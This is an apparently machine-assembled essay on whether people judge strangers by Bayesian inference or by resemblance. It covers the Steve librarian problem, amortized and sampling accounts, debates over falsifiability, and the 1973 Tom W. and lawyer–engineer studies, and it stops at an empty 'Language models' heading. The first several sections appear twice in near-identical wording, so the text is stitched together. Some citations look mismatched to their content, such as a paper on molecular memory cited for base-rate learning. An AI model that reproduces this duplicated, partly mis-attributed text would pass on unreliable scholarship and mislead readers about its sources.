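# Probabilistic inference or pattern matching: how people judge other people, and what it implies for machine reasoning

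## What probabilistic inference and pattern matching mean

Social judgement means guessing what a stranger is like, including their job, character, social group and goals, usually from only a few facts. Psychologists have two broad accounts of how people do this. In probabilistic inference, a person weighs each possibility by how common it is and how well it explains the facts, as Bayes' rule in probability theory prescribes. In pattern matching, a person compares the stranger with a stored type, such as the typical librarian, or follows a learned link from a cue to an answer, without weighing the alternatives.

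Psychologists first proposed Bayes' rule as a model of human thinking in the 1950s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). Early experiments were fairly encouraging. People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but more slowly than the rule requires, a tendency researchers called conservatism. Then in 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that people could focus on the evidence in front of them and ignore how common each possibility was. The Bayesian approach recovered in the late 1980s, when Roger Shepard and John Anderson began to ask what the best solution to a mental task would be and whether people's behaviour resembles it. Bayesian models now cover word learning, motor control and how people guess other people's goals. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text to predict the next piece of text. They can answer the same questions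 about strangers, and the same dispute has arisen about them.

### Bayes' rule and the shy librarian

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, described a man called Steve, whom a former neighbour remembers as shy, helpful, tidy and not much interested in people, with "a passion for detail". Based on their experiments, they argued that people asked to guess his job from a list that includes farmer and librarian go by how closely he resembles the stereotype of each job. They named this shortcut the representativeness heuristic.

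Judging by resemblance leaves out how many farmers there are. The United States has more than 20 male farmers for each male librarian, according to a passage from Kahneman's later book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* quoted on the economics site Econlib. The base rate, or prior, is how common a job or trait is before we know anything about the individual.

3Blue1Brown's *Bayes theorem*, a lesson from a mathematics channel, solves the problem by counting people. Suppose there are 200 farmers and 10 librarians, and the description fits 10% of the farmers and 40% of the librarians (both percentages are gut guesses). That is 20 farmers and 4 librarians. Steve is one of those 24 people, so the probability that he is a librarian is 4/24, or 1/6.

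The odds form of Bayes' rule does the same sum without the crowd. Prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds, as the LessWrong explainer *Bayes' rule* has it. The prior odds here are 1 librarian to 20 farmers. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the description is if Steve is a librarian than if he is a farmer, which makes 40% over 10%, or 4. The posterior odds are the odds once the evidence is in:

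$$\frac{P(\text{librarian}\mid d)}{P(\text{farmer}\mid d)} = \frac{P(\text{librarian})}{P(\text{farmer})}\times\frac{P(d\mid \text{librarian})}{P(d\mid \text{farmer})} = \frac{1}{20}\times\frac{0.4}{0.1} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Here *d* stands for the description, and the upright bar means "given". Odds of 1 to 5 are a probability of 1/6.

So Steve "sounds like" a librarian but is probably a farmer. The description still more than tripled his chance of being a librarian, which was 1 in 21 without it. The answer does depend on a gut guess about how well the description fits each job. Someone who thinks it fits 80% of librarians and only 2% of farmers has a likelihood ratio of 40 and posterior odds of 2 to 1, and is right to say "librarian". The answer alone therefore doesn't show that someone made a mistake. The likelihood ratio also depends on both jobs. A description typical of librarians is worthless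 as evidence if it is just as typical of farmers, and judging by similarity to the librarian stereotype misses this.

A fact about an individual can make the group's base rate irrelevant, which is called screening off. Men are taller than women on average, but once a tape measure has given Anna's height, her sex adds nothing to an estimate of it. With evidence that is merely strong, the base rate still counts, even if it no longer changes the conclusion. A library staff card with Steve's photograph might carry a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and the posterior odds that he is a librarian would then be 500 to 1, even after accounting for the larger number of farmers. A personality sketch doesn't screen off the base rate and is much weaker evidence than a staff card. One way to describe the neglect of base rates is that people treat the sketch as if it were as conclusive as a measurement or a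 staff card.

### What a judge computes, and how

A judge can arrive at 1/6 without multiplying anything. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what goes in, what should come out, and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps in between, and the implementation level covers the neurons or circuits that carry them out. *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (2019) points out that most probabilistic models of thinking belong to the computational level and involve few assumptions about the process or about things like reaction times.

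Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, use Marr's comparison with bird flight, in which aerodynamics explains why a wing has to produce lift but not which muscles and bones produce it. Griffiths and colleagues do not think that brains carry out the full probabilistic calculation, which is infeasible for realistic problems. For example, people have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor, and no practical computer could perform exact inference over arbitrary patterns of their activity.

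Their critics define a Bayesian mind more strictly. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis say it must store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from its input, and multiply the two for at least some of the rival hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that nobody thinks the mind works this way.

Their alternative relies on similarity. Suppose a person remembers past acquaintances and, on hearing about a new one, recalls those who resemble him. The memories work like a sample from the prior, since someone who has met 20 farmers for every librarian has 20 farmer memories for every librarian memory. The degree of resemblance works like the likelihood. If the person remembers 200 farmers and 10 librarians, and Steve's description brings to mind 20 of the farmers and 4 of the librarians, the implied probability that Steve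 is a librarian is 4/24, or 1/6, even though the person never stored a base rate explicitly. Now suppose another person has reduced the same acquaintances to one typical librarian and one typical farmer, and asks which is closer to Steve. This person says "librarian". Both people judge by resemblance, but individual memories preserve how many farmers and librarians a person has met, while two stereotypes don't. Only the second person is pattern matching in the sense defined above.

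### Trained mappings and small samples

In practice, the line between probabilistic inference and pattern matching blurs further. Working out each inference afresh takes a lot of computation. The alternative is to train a mapping from evidence to answer on many problems, with the results of proper inference as the target, and then use that mapping to get later answers directly. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the computation done in training is spread over all later uses. One mapping for all problems is less accurate than inference done specifically for the problem at hand, a difference that *Everything Is Prediction*, a survey of machine learning as Bayesian inference, calls the amortization gap. A system can also use both methods. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes an arrangement in which a memorized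 mapping handles common inferences, and slower computation takes over when an image is novel or ambiguous.

When it answers, an amortized judge looks just like a pattern matcher, because it goes from description to verdict without considering alternatives. Its verdicts are still about right because training pushed them towards the posterior. Whether this counts as inference seems to me partly a matter of words, but we can test one consequence, that such a judge should go wrong on problems unlike those in its training.

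## What probabilistic inference and pattern matching mean

Social judgement means guessing what a stranger is like, including their job, their character, the group they belong to and their goals, usually from only a few facts. Psychologists have two broad accounts of how people do this. In probabilistic inference, a person combines how common each possibility is with how well it explains the facts, as a theorem of probability called Bayes' rule prescribes. In pattern matching, a person compares the stranger with a stored type, such as the typical librarian, or follows a learned link from a cue to an answer, without weighing the alternatives.

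Psychologists first proposed Bayes' rule as a model of human thinking in the 1950s, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). Early experiments were fairly encouraging. People revised their beliefs in the right direction but more slowly than the rule requires, a tendency researchers called conservatism. Then in 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that people could focus on the evidence in front of them and ignore how common each possibility was. The Bayesian approach recovered in the late 1980s, when Roger Shepard and John Anderson began to ask what the best solution to a mental task would be and whether people's behaviour resembles it. Bayesian models now cover word learning, motor control and how people infer others' goals. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text to predict the next piece of text. They can answer the same questions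 about strangers, and the same dispute now extends to them.

### Bayes' rule and the shy librarian

In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described a man called Steve, whom a former neighbour remembers as shy, helpful, tidy and not much interested in people, with "a passion for detail". They concluded from their experiments that people would guess his job, from a list that includes farmer and librarian, by how closely he resembles the stereotype of each one. They named this shortcut the representativeness heuristic.

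Judging by resemblance ignores how many farmers there are. Kahneman's later book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, as quoted on the economics site Econlib, says the United States has more than 20 male farmers for each male librarian. The base rate, or prior, is how common a job or trait is, apart from anything known about the individual.

3Blue1Brown's *Bayes theorem*, a lesson from a mathematics teaching channel, solves the problem by counting people in an imagined group of 200 farmers and 10 librarians. If the description fits 40% of librarians and 10% of farmers, which is only a gut guess, it fits 4 of the librarians and 20 of the farmers. Steve is one of those 24 people, so the probability that he is a librarian is 4/24, or 1/6.

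The odds form of Bayes' rule does the same sum without the crowd. Prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds, as the LessWrong explainer *Bayes' rule* has it. The prior odds here are 1 librarian to 20 farmers. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the description is if Steve is a librarian than if he is a farmer: 40% over 10%, or 4. The posterior odds are the odds once the evidence is in:

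$$\frac{P(\text{librarian}\mid d)}{P(\text{farmer}\mid d)} = \frac{P(\text{librarian})}{P(\text{farmer})}\times\frac{P(d\mid \text{librarian})}{P(d\mid \text{farmer})} = \frac{1}{20}\times\frac{0.4}{0.1} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Here *d* stands for the description, and the upright bar means "given". Odds of 1 to 5 are a probability of 1/6.

So Steve "sounds like" a librarian but is probably a farmer. The description still more than tripled his chance of being a librarian, from 1 in 21. The answer does depend on the gut guess about how well the description fits each job. Someone who thinks it fits 80% of librarians and only 2% of farmers has a likelihood ratio of 40 and posterior odds of 2 to 1, and would be right to say "librarian". The answer alone therefore doesn't show that someone made a mistake. The likelihood ratio also compares both jobs, while similarity to the librarian stereotype does not.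 A description can be perfectly typical of librarians and still be worthless as evidence if it is just as typical of farmers.

A fact about an individual can make the group's base rate irrelevant, which is called screening off. Men are taller than women on average, but once we have measured Anna's height, her sex adds nothing to an estimate of it. Strong evidence can outweigh a base rate without screening it off. A library staff card with Steve's photograph might carry a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which would make the posterior odds 500 to 1 that he is a librarian. The number of farmers still enters that calculation, but it no longer changes the conclusion. One way to describe the neglect of base rates is that people treat a thin personality sketch as if it screened off the base rate.

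### What a judge computes, and how

A judge can arrive at 1/6 without multiplying anything. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what goes in, what should come out, and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps in between, and the implementation level covers the neurons or circuits that carry them out. Most probabilistic models of thinking belong to the computational level, as *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (2019) points out, and involve few assumptions about mental processes or measures such as reaction times.

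Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, borrow Marr's comparison with bird flight. Aerodynamics explains what a wing has to achieve, but not which muscles and bones achieve it. Griffiths and colleagues do not think that brains carry out the full probabilistic calculation, which is infeasible for realistic problems. Smell alone involves about 1,000 receptors, and exact inference from an arbitrary pattern of their activity is computationally intractable.

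Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), have a stricter idea of a Bayesian mind. They require that it store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from its input, and multiply the two for at least some of the rival hypotheses. In their comment on the paper, Griffiths and colleagues say they suspect that nobody believes the mind works this way.

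Their alternative is based on similarity. Suppose a person remembers past acquaintances and, on hearing about someone new, recalls those who resemble him. The memories work like a sample from the prior, since someone who has met 20 farmers for every librarian has 20 farmer memories for every librarian memory. The degree of resemblance works like the likelihood. If this person remembers 200 farmers and 10 librarians, and Steve's description brings to mind 20 of the farmers and 4 of the librarians, they will estimate a 1/6 chance that Steve is a librarian, without ever having stored the base rate explicitly. Now suppose another person remembers only one typical librarian and one typical farmer, and asks which is closer to Steve. This person says "librarian". Both people judge by resemblance, but the second no longer has any record of how many librarians and farmers they have met.

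### Trained mappings and small samples

The distinction blurs further when a system learns to reproduce the results of probabilistic inference. Working out each inference from scratch takes a lot of computation, so a system can instead be trained on many problems to map evidence directly to the answer that proper inference would give. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. One mapping for all problems is less accurate than a fresh inference for each, a difference that *Everything Is Prediction*, a survey of machine learning as Bayesian inference, calls the amortization gap. A system can also use both methods. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes an arrangement in which a memorized mapping handles common inferences and slower computation takes over when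 an image is novel or ambiguous.

When it answers, an amortized judge looks just like a pattern matcher, because it goes from a description to a verdict without considering alternatives. Its verdicts are still about right because training pushed them towards the posterior. Whether to call this inference is partly a matter of terminology, but such a judge should make mistakes on problems unlike those in its training, and that can be tested.

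People do seem to go wrong in that way. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) set out to explain why people underreact to priors in some studies and to evidence in others. They propose that the brain has a limited mapping of this kind, tuned to approximate the true posterior on average across the problems it meets, and so more accurate on the common ones. They could shift people between the two errors by changing the mix of problems. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes one such effect: people who repeatedly saw informative evidence alongside uninformative base rates learned to ignore base rates, and then made mistakes on problems where base rates mattered.

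Another cheap route is to imagine a few cases and count. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, use a coconut shy, the fairground game of knocking a coconut off a stick. Say a player imagines a single throw, which hits the coconut and knocks it off. Plain counting then gives a probability of 1 for "hit", 1 for "hit and falls" and 0 for "hit and stays put". These add up properly and are absurdly confident. (Jacob Bernoulli reckoned that practical certainty about a probability, to within 0.02, takes more than 25,000 samples.) Zhu and colleagues suggest that people temper the count with a mild prior, in effect adding a small number β to each side of the tally:

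$$\hat{P}(\text{event}) = \frac{N_{\text{event}}+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

N is the number of imagined cases. With β = 1 the three estimates become 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Each is more sensible on its own, but "hit and falls" and "hit and stays put" now add up to 1, while "hit" is only 2/3, which breaks the laws of probability. The formula also produces conservatism, the avoidance of extreme estimates. If the event happens in all of eight imagined throws, the estimate is still only 9/10. Errors like these could therefore come from inference with limited computation as easily as from no inference at all.

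### Can a Bayesian model fail?

An account of probabilistic inference that includes exact inference, trained mappings and small numbers of samples needs to be falsifiable. Suppose someone puts the probability that Steve is a librarian at 80%. They could get this figure by ignoring the relative numbers of farmers and librarians and directly comparing the 40% of librarians who fit his description with the 10% of farmers who do. This looks like base-rate neglect, but *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) shows that complete neglect is mathematically equivalent to Bayes' rule with equal priors. A theorist who can choose any prior can therefore redescribe the mistake as correct reasoning by someone who thinks librarians are as numerous as farmers.

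The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love raised objections of this kind in 2011, and Bowers and Davis followed in 2012 with a list of cases. In one, a model explains that objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast because the evidence is poor, so a prior belief that things mostly move slowly has more influence. Its builders admitted that they had no direct evidence for that prior. Later experiments found that fast objects at low contrast often seem faster than they are, and a defender of the model replied that a prior with a rise at high speeds would fit that too. In another case, goalkeepers would stop more penalties if they waited to see where the ball goes, but they mostly jump early. One analysis makes this optimal by assuming that they also care about how it feels to concede a goal while standing still. Bowers and Davis find the analysis reasonable, but they object that researchers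 would also have called goalkeepers optimal if they had waited.

Griffiths and colleagues reply that the critics confuse models with frameworks. A particular model, with its priors written down, makes predictions that can turn out wrong. The general Bayesian approach cannot be tested that way, and neither can the germ theory of disease. Scientists judge such frameworks by whether they keep producing good models. Griffiths and colleagues also argue that neural-network models have just as many adjustable parts, but less visible ones. Chater, Goodman and colleagues had already argued in *The imaginary fundamentalists* (2011) that the "Bayesian Fundamentalism" Jones and Love attacked does not exist.

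The reply is fair about frameworks but does less to defend an individual model, because, as Bowers and Davis answered, another set of priors and likelihoods would quite likely fit the same data just as well. Marcus and Davis (2013) found in their case studies that several probabilistic models often apply to one task, only some of which fit the data. It matters a good deal where the priors come from. In a study that both sides discuss, Griffiths and Tenenbaum derived their predictions from the real distributions of everyday quantities, such as film takings and baking times for cakes, which left them little room to adjust the priors. A prior that someone works out backwards from the answers it is meant to explain gives a model very little support, at least until the model predicts something new.

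### Four tests

Four tests help to tell the accounts apart, and they apply to people and machines alike.

The amount test checks whether the size of a judgement matches what Bayes' rule gives from the judge's own numbers. The theorist asks the judge how many farmers there are per librarian and what share of each the description fits, multiplies, and compares the result with the judge's estimate for Steve. This keeps the theorist from choosing a prior to fit the judgement. Testing only the direction of a judgement would be too easy, as an urn problem from Tversky and Kahneman illustrates. Two thirds of the balls in an urn are of one colour, red or white. One person draws 4 red and 1 white, and another draws 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds on a mostly red urn and each white ball halves them, so the odds are 8 to 1 after the small sample and 16 to 1 after the large one. Most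 people find the small sample more convincing, and the odds they give are far too close to even. A judge could pass the amount test without calculating anything, since a well-trained mapping would pass too, and failing may only mean that people are bad at putting numbers on what they believe.

The base-rate test changes only how common the possibilities are. If there are 2 farmers per librarian instead of 20, the posterior odds on "librarian" rise from 1:5 to 2:1. The odds rise tenfold whatever the likelihood ratio is, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how well the description fits anybody. A judge who goes purely by resemblance gives the same answer both times. A changed answer therefore rules out pure resemblance, but it does not establish Bayes' rule, because any rough adjustment in the right direction would also change the answer. An unchanged answer may also be reasonable, because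 the evidence may screen off the base rate or the judge may not believe the stated figure. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* gives the example of a problem that sets the rate of pneumonia at 50%, which nobody would believe.

The rewording test changes names and phrasing but leaves the problem the same. It matters most for language models, since the Steve puzzle has appeared with its solution in a famous article, a bestseller and web lessons, and a model could answer "farmer" from memory. If the answer changes when Steve becomes Martin and the jobs become two invented trades with the same numbers, the original answer probably came from memory or a stereotype. Keeping the problem the same is difficult, because a name can carry information about age or background. A system that fails the test may also still be doing approximate inference. People give a different probability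 to "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" than to "a lawyer", and Zhu and colleagues explain this by sampling, since the named examples affect which cases come to mind.

The process test examines how an answer is produced, using response times, errors under mental load, brain data, or a machine's internal activity. A simple version repeats the same question. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which people combined several uncertain cues and saw the same trials more than once. Excluding perceptual and motor errors, about two thirds of the departures from the Bayesian answer were random, varying from one occasion to the next. That fits a mind that draws samples better than one that applies a fixed wrong rule. Response times cannot count against a Bayesian model at Marr's computational level, because such a model makes no predictions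 about timing. Sampling models can be tested on timing, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* aims to explain choices, confidence and response times with a single mechanism. In machines, researchers can also alter the internal activity directly, but finding a base rate inside a network does not show that the network used it.

### Two questions about machines

Discussions of AI often confuse whether a machine reasons correctly with whether it reasons as people do. Suppose most people who read the numbers for Steve say 80%, when the correct answer is 1/6. A program that answers 1/6 is right but unlike most people, while one that answers 80% is wrong but at first sight seems rather human. According to OECS, a neural network that does well on problems of this kind is probably approximating Bayesian inference. That bears on whether the network reasons correctly, but doesn't show whether it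 reasons as people do.

The standards of comparison differ too. The standard for correctness is Bayes' rule, applied to the numbers in the problem. The standard for likeness is how people answer the same problem, errors included, so their answers have to be collected. A machine could match the average human answer on every item using a process that no person uses. The amount test would miss this. Rewording the items might reveal it, if the machine's answers broke down where people's did not. Otherwise, detecting it would take evidence about the process.

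## Lawyer or engineer: guessing a job from a description

In the best-known test of whether people use base rates, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed two groups of people the same personality sketches. They told one group that most of the men in the pool were engineers and the other that most were lawyers, but the two groups gave almost the same answers about the men's jobs. The study is one of seven in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), which provides much of the evidence that people judge strangers by resemblance.

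### Tom W.

The paper starts with a sketch of an imaginary graduate student, Tom W. It describes him as highly intelligent but not truly creative, fond of "neat and tidy systems", and a dull writer apart from an occasional corny pun or flash of science fiction. He has little sympathy for other people but a deep moral sense.

Three groups each answered a different question. The first group, 69 people who never saw the sketch, estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields. The second group, 65 people, ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. The third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. This group also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch in Tom's last year of school, using projective tests, which ask people to interpret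 ambiguous material such as inkblots.

| Field | Estimated base rate | Mean similarity rank | Mean likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
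| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The likelihood ranks follow the similarity ranks almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.97. Their correlation with the base rates is −0.65, so the psychology students tended to think Tom more likely to be in the smaller fields. More than 95% of them ranked computer science as more likely than humanities and education, although the base-rate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students.

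That ordering isn't necessarily wrong, since an accurate sketch might be informative enough to outweigh odds of 3 to 1. Whether the students made a mistake depends on how reliable they thought the evidence was. Kahneman and Tversky asked them how often predictions from projective tests would pick the right one of the nine fields, and the median answer was 23%. Always guessing humanities and education would be right about 20% of the time, according to the base-rate group's figures. So the students ranked the fields as if the sketch were accurate, even though they thought the tests were nearly worthless.

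A 1972 preprint of Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* describes a follow-up that the published version omits. After the ranking, the experimenters told the same students that Tom was at a school of education, training to teach disabled children, and asked them to explain this. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate. Most pointed to something in it that fitted, such as Tom's deep moral sense, or suggested that he had a need to deal with inferiors.

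In another study, people read sketches of five ninth-grade boys and ranked the fields each might have later entered. To vary the apparent quality of the evidence, the experimenters told some people that predictions like these are right 55% of the time, and others 27%. The people who expected less accuracy were less confident in their first choices (56% against 70%), but their rankings were no closer to the base rates. Everyone then ranked the fields for Don, about whom they knew only that he was a graduate student, and these rankings did follow the base rates, with a correlation of 0.74. People evidently knew roughly how common the fields were, and used this when they had nothing else to go on.

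### Thirty engineers and seventy lawyers

In the Tom W. study, people had to supply the base rates from general knowledge, and they might not have thought of them. The lawyer–engineer study gave people the base rates. Its cover story told one group of 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each, and that the five descriptions on the form were drawn at random from these 100. A second group of 86 read the same story with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups could earn a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel. One description was of Jack, a careful and conservative 45-year-old with four children, no interest in politics, and a liking for carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

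The base-rate test works whatever the likelihood ratio of Jack's description is. Call that ratio *R*, and let *O* be the posterior odds that Jack is an engineer, with the number of engineers in the pool as a subscript:

$$\frac{O_{70}}{O_{30}}=\frac{(70/30)\times R}{(30/70)\times R}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2\approx 5.44$$

*R* cancels, so the odds in the two groups should differ by a factor of 5.44 for every description. If the group with 30 engineers says 50%, the group with 70 should say about 84%.

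The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%, a factor of about 1.2 in odds. The difference was statistically significant, so the base rates had some effect, but for each description the two groups' answers were closer to being identical than to satisfying the Bayesian relation.

Shavit (2026) notes in *Two base rates, two weights* that researchers almost always express this shortfall, base-rate neglect, as a single weight on the prior. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the prior odds are raised to the power *w*, which is 1 for someone who follows the rule and 0 for someone who ignores the base rate. The two groups' odds should then differ by a factor of 5.44 to the power *w*. A factor of 1.2 gives a *w* of roughly 0.12, which is imprecise because it comes from averages.

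Two further questions make the result harder to explain away. When asked about a man chosen at random from the pool, with no description, the two groups gave the correct answers, 30% and 70%. The other question was about Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, able, motivated and well liked by colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers. The correct answers are again 30% and 70%, since a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior odds unchanged, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

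The neglect is hard to explain here as correct reasoning from equal priors, because the same people had shown that they could take the priors from the text. Resemblance easily explains their judgments about Dick. He is as much like the typical engineer as the typical lawyer, so someone who turns resemblance into a probability says 50%.

### Representativeness as a theory

Kahneman and Tversky (1972) proposed in *Subjective Probability* that an event seems probable to the degree that it resembles the population it comes from and reflects the process that produced it. This can be tested with predictions about people. Factors that change the true probability but not the resemblance, such as base rates and the reliability of the evidence, should not affect the answer.

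Predictions of quantities, such as a student's grades, test the part about reliability. Here the group's average takes the place of the base rate. If the evidence is perfect, a forecaster can predict extreme grades for some students. If it is useless, the best forecast for every student is the average. In between, forecasts should shrink towards the average, which statisticians call regression. In one study, people read five adjectives that a counsellor had supposedly used to describe each of several college freshmen. Some judged how impressive each description was compared with those of the rest of the class, and others predicted the student's class standing at the end of the year. Predictions should vary much less than impressions, because a lot can happen in a year. But the standard deviations of the two sets of judgements were 24.0 and 25.7 percentile points, which do not differ significantly.

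In another study, three groups predicted students' grade averages from the same ten percentile scores, but each group believed the scores measured something different. The first group thought they showed the students' standing in grades, so it only had to convert one scale to another. The second thought they came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's score could vary a lot with mood and sleep, yet its predictions were just as spread out as the first group's. The third thought the scores measured sense of humour, and its predictions were somewhat less spread out. People apparently made more cautious predictions when the trait didn't resemble academic ability, as with humour, but not when the scores were unreliable.

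Expertise did not seem to help much. Experienced assessors in the Israeli army knew that their predictions of grades at officer school correlated only modestly with the results, between 0.2 and 0.4. Yet the grades they predicted had almost the same distribution as the real ones, except that they predicted too few failures. Kahneman and Tversky also asked their psychology graduate students to explain why flying instructors had found that pilots usually did worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre. None of the students suggested that an unusually good performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the instructor says.

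The theory did come with limits. Kahneman and Tversky expected base rates to count for more when people have no stereotype to match, as with winners and losers of a fellowship, and expected very extreme base rates to have some effect even when stereotypes are clear. They left the exact conditions to later research. (The theory also predicts that a detailed story can seem more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, which is the conjunction error.)

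### Doubts about the draw

The calculation that gives 5.44 assumes that the descriptions came at random from the pool. If an experimenter picks Jack because he makes an interesting puzzle, the 30/70 split in the pool is little help in guessing his job. Participants in 1973 had no evidence of random selection except the cover story, which was false, at least about Dick. A person who suspected this would have been right to ignore the base rates for the descriptions and still use them for the man with no description, which is the pattern Kahneman and Tversky found.

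Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, argued that people treat the problem as one of revising a probability only if they picture it as involving random sampling, so they had participants draw the descriptions themselves. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), who review this work in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, report that people neglect base rates considerably less when they perform or watch the draw. This is hard to explain if people judge by resemblance alone, because Jack resembles an engineer just as much whoever draws his description.

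Another explanation is that people normally assume that what someone tells them in conversation is relevant. If an experimenter hands them a paragraph about Jack's hobbies and then asks about his job, they naturally take the question to be about the paragraph. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues tested this in 1991 by changing the supposed source of the description. Participants relied on it more when it was presented as a psychologist's profile than as information put together by a computer. The assumption of relevance also helps explain the answers about Dick, since few people expect a psychologist to supply a useless description.

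Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that researchers had oversold the fallacy. He concluded that people almost always use base rates, to a degree that depends on the structure of the task and how they represent it. According to his review, base rates have more influence when people learn them implicitly, from experience. He also doubted that many tasks fit the simple Bayesian standard well enough to count as tests of it. A commentary on the review, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater* (1996), found it persuasive but suggested that it might overstate the case, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard.

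Part of this dispute is about how to describe a small effect. The five-point difference found in 1973 is consistent with both Koehler's claim that people use base rates and Kahneman and Tversky's claim that they use them far too little. Summaries sometimes overstated the data, as when Tversky and Kahneman described the two groups' judgements in 1974 as essentially the same.

Gigerenzer (1991) went further than Koehler and argued that a better understanding of probability judgement could make apparently stable errors "disappear, reappear, or even invert". Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that he had misrepresented their position and ignored critical evidence. They argued that people also make large systematic errors when judging frequencies, not only when judging the probability of a single case.

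The type of experiment seems to matter a good deal. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that probability theory was a good basis for models of human inference. Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion only seven years later. Most earlier experiments on prediction gave people many trials on unfamiliar material, with feedback. The 1973 studies asked for a few judgements based on existing stereotypes and gave no feedback. Kahneman and Tversky noted this difference themselves.

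### Using each person's own numbers

The factor of 5.44 only helps in comparing groups. To check individual answers, Ferreira and colleagues used a form of the amount test. They asked 80 students in Lisbon what percentage of each occupation fitted each of six descriptions, then chose base rates for each student so that the correct answer would be 25%, 50% or 75%. For example, if a student thought that 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers enjoy science fiction and writing code, the problem would describe a pool of 10 engineers and 90 lawyers and remind the student of those two percentages. The correct probability that the person is an engineer would then be 25%.

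The median answers were 25%, 50% and 60%, which looks very accurate. But the means were 33%, 47% and 56%, and a typical answer was about 20 points away from the correct one. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people were averaging the base rate and the description instead of multiplying odds. Averaging goes wrong when the two point the same way, since Bayes' rule then gives an answer more extreme than either suggests alone. But a general reluctance to give extreme answers would also pull 25% up and 75% down, and the data do not clearly distinguish these explanations. The students also had advantages over the 1973 participants, because their base rates changed from problem to problem, which draws attention to the rates, and they could see their own estimates.

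The experiment mainly tested whether reflective people do better. The students took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. High scorers missed the correct answer by 17 points on average, compared with 23 for low scorers. But the high scorers' answers tended to be too low, by 12 points on average, while the low scorers missed in both directions, so their errors almost cancelled out to an average of less than one point. Averaging several answers from each student could therefore make the less reflective students look more Bayesian, even though their individual answers were worse. The sample is small, and the effects of reflection are modest.

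### Replications, and judging by appearance

Chan and Feldman have planned to replicate all seven studies in the 1973 paper as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data. According to Rahal's *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited* (2024), the plan was accepted in principle in May 2024, with a target of 800 participants recruited online through Prolific. No results seem to have appeared yet.

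Chan and Feldman's *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609* classes the lawyer–engineer study and those after it as close replications, and the two studies of graduate fields as looser, conceptual ones. Every participant will take part in all of the studies. One reviewer, Naseem Dillman-Hasso, objected that people may learn from one problem how to do the next, and added that Prolific's users are experienced with studies (the median participant in his own sample had completed 1,719). Another, Peter White, suggested separately analysing whichever study each person saw first. Even a clear success would leave open the disputed question of whether anybody believes the draw was random, because a close replication of the lawyer–engineer study keeps the original cover story.

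Base rates do shift judgements in a more everyday task, guessing a stranger's group from appearance. When people are unsure, they tend to give the unstigmatized answer, for example classing a stranger as straight more readily than as gay. They might do this because straight people are more common, or out of kindness. Viera et al. separated these explanations in four studies, mostly using invented groups so that they could set how common and how stigmatized each group was. Base rates consistently biased classifications, and stigma did not. A final study with a group stigmatized in real life gave similar results.

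This contradicts the 1973 findings less than it seems to. Invented groups have no established stereotype for a face to match, and Kahneman and Tversky expected base rates to count in such cases. The study with a real group is harder to explain by resemblance alone. Still, the shift passes the base-rate test but not the amount test.

### Language models

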